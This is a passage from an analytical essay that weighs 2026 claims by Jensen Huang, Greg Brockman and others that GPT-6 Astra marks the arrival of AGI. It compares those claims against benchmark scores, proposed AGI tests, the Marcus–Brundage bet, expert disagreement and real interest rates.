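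The news study is better evidence against current systems than against behavioural tests. Overconfidence is a behaviour, and testers could detect it by scoring a system's confidence as well as its verdicts. They could find the limits of the pigeons' ability by giving them a different kind of problem. Both examples are therefore reasons to use a wider range of tests.

The critics' appeal to history is weaker than it looks. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the original standard, but it measures only the rewards an agent earns, not how it earns them. They also treat economic definitions of AGI as a recent dilution, but Gubrud's 1997 definition already concerned industrial and military work. Semafor reported in the spring that Gubrud, the physicist who invented the term, had recently said AGI was already here.

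Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from it. But this economic evidence is mostly about how firms use AI, not what it can do.

The test results of that spring supported the critics' main point. In March the best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that are designed to be unfamiliar and that members of the public could often finish within minutes. That score is hard to reconcile with human-level general intelligence. By September, though, GPT-6 Astra was doing far better on the same games, so the critics' case against newer systems has to rely more on tests of real work.

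### Huang's two standards

In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, whether an AI could meet an unusual standard for AGI by starting a technology company and making it worth $1 billion, perhaps within five to 20 years. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’*, reports that Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." Huang then pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. His example, according to R&D World, was an agent that makes an app that is briefly popular and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

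One such success would be weak evidence of ability, because luck has a lot to do with which apps become popular. If a million agents each launched an app with a one-in-a-million chance of becoming worth $1 billion, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded, even if none of them knew how to run a company.

By September nobody had shown even that one success. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Gil Luria, a technology analyst, who said that Astra could theoretically build such a company but called the idea "a hypothetical" until somebody sees it happen. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, while the AI fell behind on the rent and approved leave requests without considering them. Many human shopkeepers also lose money at first, so this is only modest evidence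 against AI managers, but it is the opposite of what Huang's claim would suggest.

On 6 September, three days after OpenAI launched Astra, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and said OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. He didn't define AGI this time or mention the billion-dollar company, which sceptics could at least have asked to see in March, so they had nothing specific to check.

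### What Brockman said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had come closer to naming a general standard in the spring. According to R&D World, he said of progress toward AGI, "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there." He expected AGI within a couple of years. Its abilities would still be uneven, but even the weakest would be strong enough for it to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

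At the launch of Astra on 3 September, he told reporters that people might look back and say AGI was created "about this time", and perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He also welcomed them to the AGI era. Huxiu reports that when asked whether this was a formal announcement, he described AGI as more of a mission-level, spiritual concept. In a separate interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

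News reports differ on whether Brockman used a definition. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) says that neither he nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which the article describes as systems generally smarter than humans. But the charter refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work, a different standard that needs different evidence.

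One can still hold Astra to the standard Brockman gave in the spring. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of workflows with several steps. Astra is clearly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 75 minutes per task, compared with Astra's 40. But Astra still fails more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0 and more than half on AutomationBench.

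These scores don't look like those of a system that can do almost anything people do on a computer. But faulty test items may have caused some of the failures, as happened with SWE-bench, and people would presumably fail some of the tasks too. Without a human baseline, the scores can't show how far Astra's floor is below a person's.

### The AGI Society's comparison

AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published its comparison of Astra with the proposed tests on 10 September. The society says that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, so it uses a wide range of proposals, including Turing's game, psychological tests, Levels of AGI and the tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet. It credits Astra with results on several dimensions that researchers have proposed, and says that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on others.

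AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test. The table likewise groups some of the main proposals by whether the known evidence comes from Astra itself.

| Test | What the system must do | Evidence in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games | Astra's own scores, from ARC Prize |
| OSWorld 2.0 and similar benchmarks | Operate a computer and do office tasks | Astra's own scores, from OpenAI |
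| Nilsson's employment test | Do people's ordinary jobs | Astra's scores on separate tasks, but not on whole jobs |
| Imitation game | Pass for a person in conversation | Earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace test | Originate something its designers can't explain | Earlier GPT models |
| Human ability profile | Match a well-educated adult in ten domains | GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | None known for Astra |
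| Robot Student Test | Study at a university as a student does | None known for Astra |
| Piaget-MacGyver Room | Solve problems with whatever is in the room | None known for Astra |

All of Astra's own results in the table come from work on a screen. Scientific American says that people often attribute the coffee test to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The test would require a robot, so a failure might be caused by the robot's hands rather than by Astra. For driving, robotics and laboratory science, AGI Society cites benchmarks and studies of specialised systems, such as Waymo's self-driving cars, so the results are evidence of AI's abilities but not of Astra's.

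Results from earlier GPT models are some evidence about Astra, because newer models are usually better. But they aren't better at everything, as o3-mini's trouble with sarcasm showed. Astra might be better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics and worse at passing for a shy 19-year-old. Repeating Jones and Bergen's experiment would be an easy way to find out.

We would learn more about Astra from a month of ordinary office work that nobody had prepared it for than from several of the older tests. We would learn much less from a new result on the Lovelace test, because of that test's flaws. The number of missing results is therefore a poor measure of how much remains unknown about Astra.

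### How Astra does on the Marcus–Brundage tasks

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, posted on launch day, Gary Marcus (2026) wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. He accepted that several reports suggested the model was a genuine advance. He thought the key question was how robust its new abilities were, and suspected that it would do best where a computer can check the answer. He called these judgements very tentative.

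Evidence on a few of the tasks has appeared since. OpenAI says Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof that another of its models had produced. This is close to the task of putting proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify, although a judge would want to see it done with proofs by many authors. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it might learn the basics of ordinary video games quickly, but the ARC games are much simpler than most games people buy.

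The evidence for legal briefs is a testimonial in OpenAI's announcement. An executive at Harvey, which develops AI for lawyers, said Astra approached legal work like "a discerning lawyer" and noticed unsupported assumptions. A judge of the bet would need to see many briefs and look up every case they cited.

Even if Astra could do all three of these tasks, Brundage would need five more, and there is little evidence about most of the others. Roytburg presents the list as a concrete version of the well-educated adult standard, but few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-worthy screenplay. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts, saying that Marcus helped develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, then answered Huang with a list of tasks that partly describes superintelligence.

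Forrester is right that failing the prize-level tasks wouldn't show that Astra is less capable than an ordinary adult. But Marcus and Brundage agreed on their list at the end of 2024, long before Astra, so Marcus didn't invent it to exclude this model. He could also cite the definition he helped write, because Astra has no score under it and so nobody can use it to show that the model qualifies.

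### One system or several

The Navier–Stokes proof and the 722 mathematical manuscripts came from an internal OpenAI model that the company describes as more capable than Astra. GPT-4.5 won the Turing test, GPT-5.4 had the high published score on GDPval, and an older, specialised program explored Montezuma's Revenge.

Adding all of these abilities together and attributing them to Astra would be a mistake, because a general system must be able to use its different abilities in the same piece of work, such as finding a proof, explaining it to a sceptical colleague and then fixing the program that checks it. Nilsson's employment test and the older Metaculus question both require a single system partly for this reason.

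The distinction matters less to someone who claims that OpenAI has built AGI internally, because the internal model may be able to do everything Astra can and more. But outsiders can't test that model, and Astra's scores can't establish that it is AGI.

Sceptics sometimes make the same mistake. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". That same weekend he had asked an AI to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded only after he supervised it for three hours. He was using GPT-5.6, so his experience is only indirect evidence about Astra.

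### Why people who saw the same results disagreed

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same information about Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, says that AGI arrived with language models. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely hold a conversation. To predict the next word in any text, they had to learn a great deal about the world, and people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

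On this view, AGI was already several years old when Astra launched. Agüera y Arcas's definition gives a clear answer, but its threshold is low, because a system can attempt almost any task and still do most of them badly. Employers and regulators usually need to know how well a system does those tasks.

Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before companies adopted the term, thinks today's systems don't qualify. He says a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would have read much less, yet would learn and reason much better. This resembles Chollet's emphasis on efficient learning but sets a far higher threshold, which no person could meet either.

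Ben Goertzel has used Astra and says it is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. Legg's definition requires only what people can typically do, so a machine that could do everything Goertzel does would easily qualify. Goertzel's complaint about creativity is more relevant to his own definition, which requires a system to solve problems its makers never anticipated.

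Others disagree about what a single score means. Brockman wrote on X that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", while ARC Prize said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Journalists also explain the gap between Astra's two scores differently. Live Science cites researchers who attribute its record-breaking scores to heavy prompt optimisation, whereas Business Standard compares the harness behind the higher score to letting a person remember what they have just tried. Business Standard's comparison is closer to the truth, since OpenAI's settings contained no knowledge of the games.

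Even if everyone accepted the higher score, it would measure only part of what people mean by AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age, in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, that the games test fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and efficient adaptation. He thinks the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. Evidence on other abilities is missing partly because nobody is required to collect it. Developers can choose which benchmarks to include in an announcement, and independent researchers may not get access to a model until launch day or later.

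Several people in the dispute also benefit from a particular answer. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sells it chips. In his post, Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there and was raising about $3 billion. Marcus accused Huang of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat", but Marcus has a bet at stake and has long criticised language models.

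This is a reason to give more weight to evidence that outsiders can check, and to notice when people speak against their apparent interests, though it does not show that anyone is wrong. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that called for extreme caution and predicted that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He evidently thinks the technology is powerful, which is different from saying it is AGI.

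### Asking the bond market

Share prices are weak evidence about AGI. Investors lose money if they are wrong about it in either direction, but prices also depend on competition, debt and how much good news investors already expect. After Huang's post, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%, while Nvidia's fell 2%.

Halperin prefers real interest rates, which are rates adjusted for inflation. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates. If investors believed some AI executives' forecasts of 10% annual growth, real rates should therefore be near 10%.

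Real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of the rise to spending on data centres. They are still far below 10%, and Astra's release hardly changed them. He also cites a paper in which Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points around major model releases.

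This is good evidence that investors don't expect an imminent economic explosion, though they could be wrong. It also measures only the expected effect of AI on growth, which is not part of most definitions of AGI. A system could match a typical adult at every mental task and still be too expensive, too unreliable or too tightly regulated to double the growth rate.

### Whether there will be a single moment

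In his 2022 essay, Russell predicted that there would be "no single moment" at which AI exceeds human intelligence, because its abilities are too uneven to measure on a single scale. Computers also have enormous advantages over people in speed, memory and the amount of information they can take in, so he expected them to be far ahead in many areas by the time they became competent in the last few. He thought direct comparisons with people would be meaningless by then.

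The record so far mostly supports him. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, Russell's textbook co-author, announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Chen and colleagues did so in 2026, as did Huang, who has now declared AGI three times by Roytburg's count. Machines also reached human level in different abilities at very different times. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, a language model won Turing's game in 2025, and no machine is yet known to have passed the coffee test.

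Russell was less right that a single scale is "completely inapplicable" to AI. His examples were a search engine, which remembers, and a chess program, which plans, but one language model can now do some of both. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a single scale that is useful for comparing models with each other, though not with people.

He also goes too far in saying that comparisons with people would eventually be meaningless. A patient choosing between a surgeon and a machine would still want to know which makes fewer mistakes, even if the machine were far better than anyone at chess and translation.

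People could agree on a date for the arrival of AGI even though no natural moment marks it. Many countries treat children as adults from their eighteenth birthday, although children grow up gradually. People could likewise date AGI from the first pass on something like the 16-cell test. Everyone would know what the date meant, even though it would be partly arbitrary.

People have different thresholds in mind for AGI, and a system crosses them at different times. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could therefore go on disagreeing for years after a machine had learned to do every job in the economy. Huxiu argues that the dispute itself shows AGI hasn't arrived, because people would stop arguing if a system had crossed the threshold. That inference would be reasonable only if everyone had the same threshold in mind.
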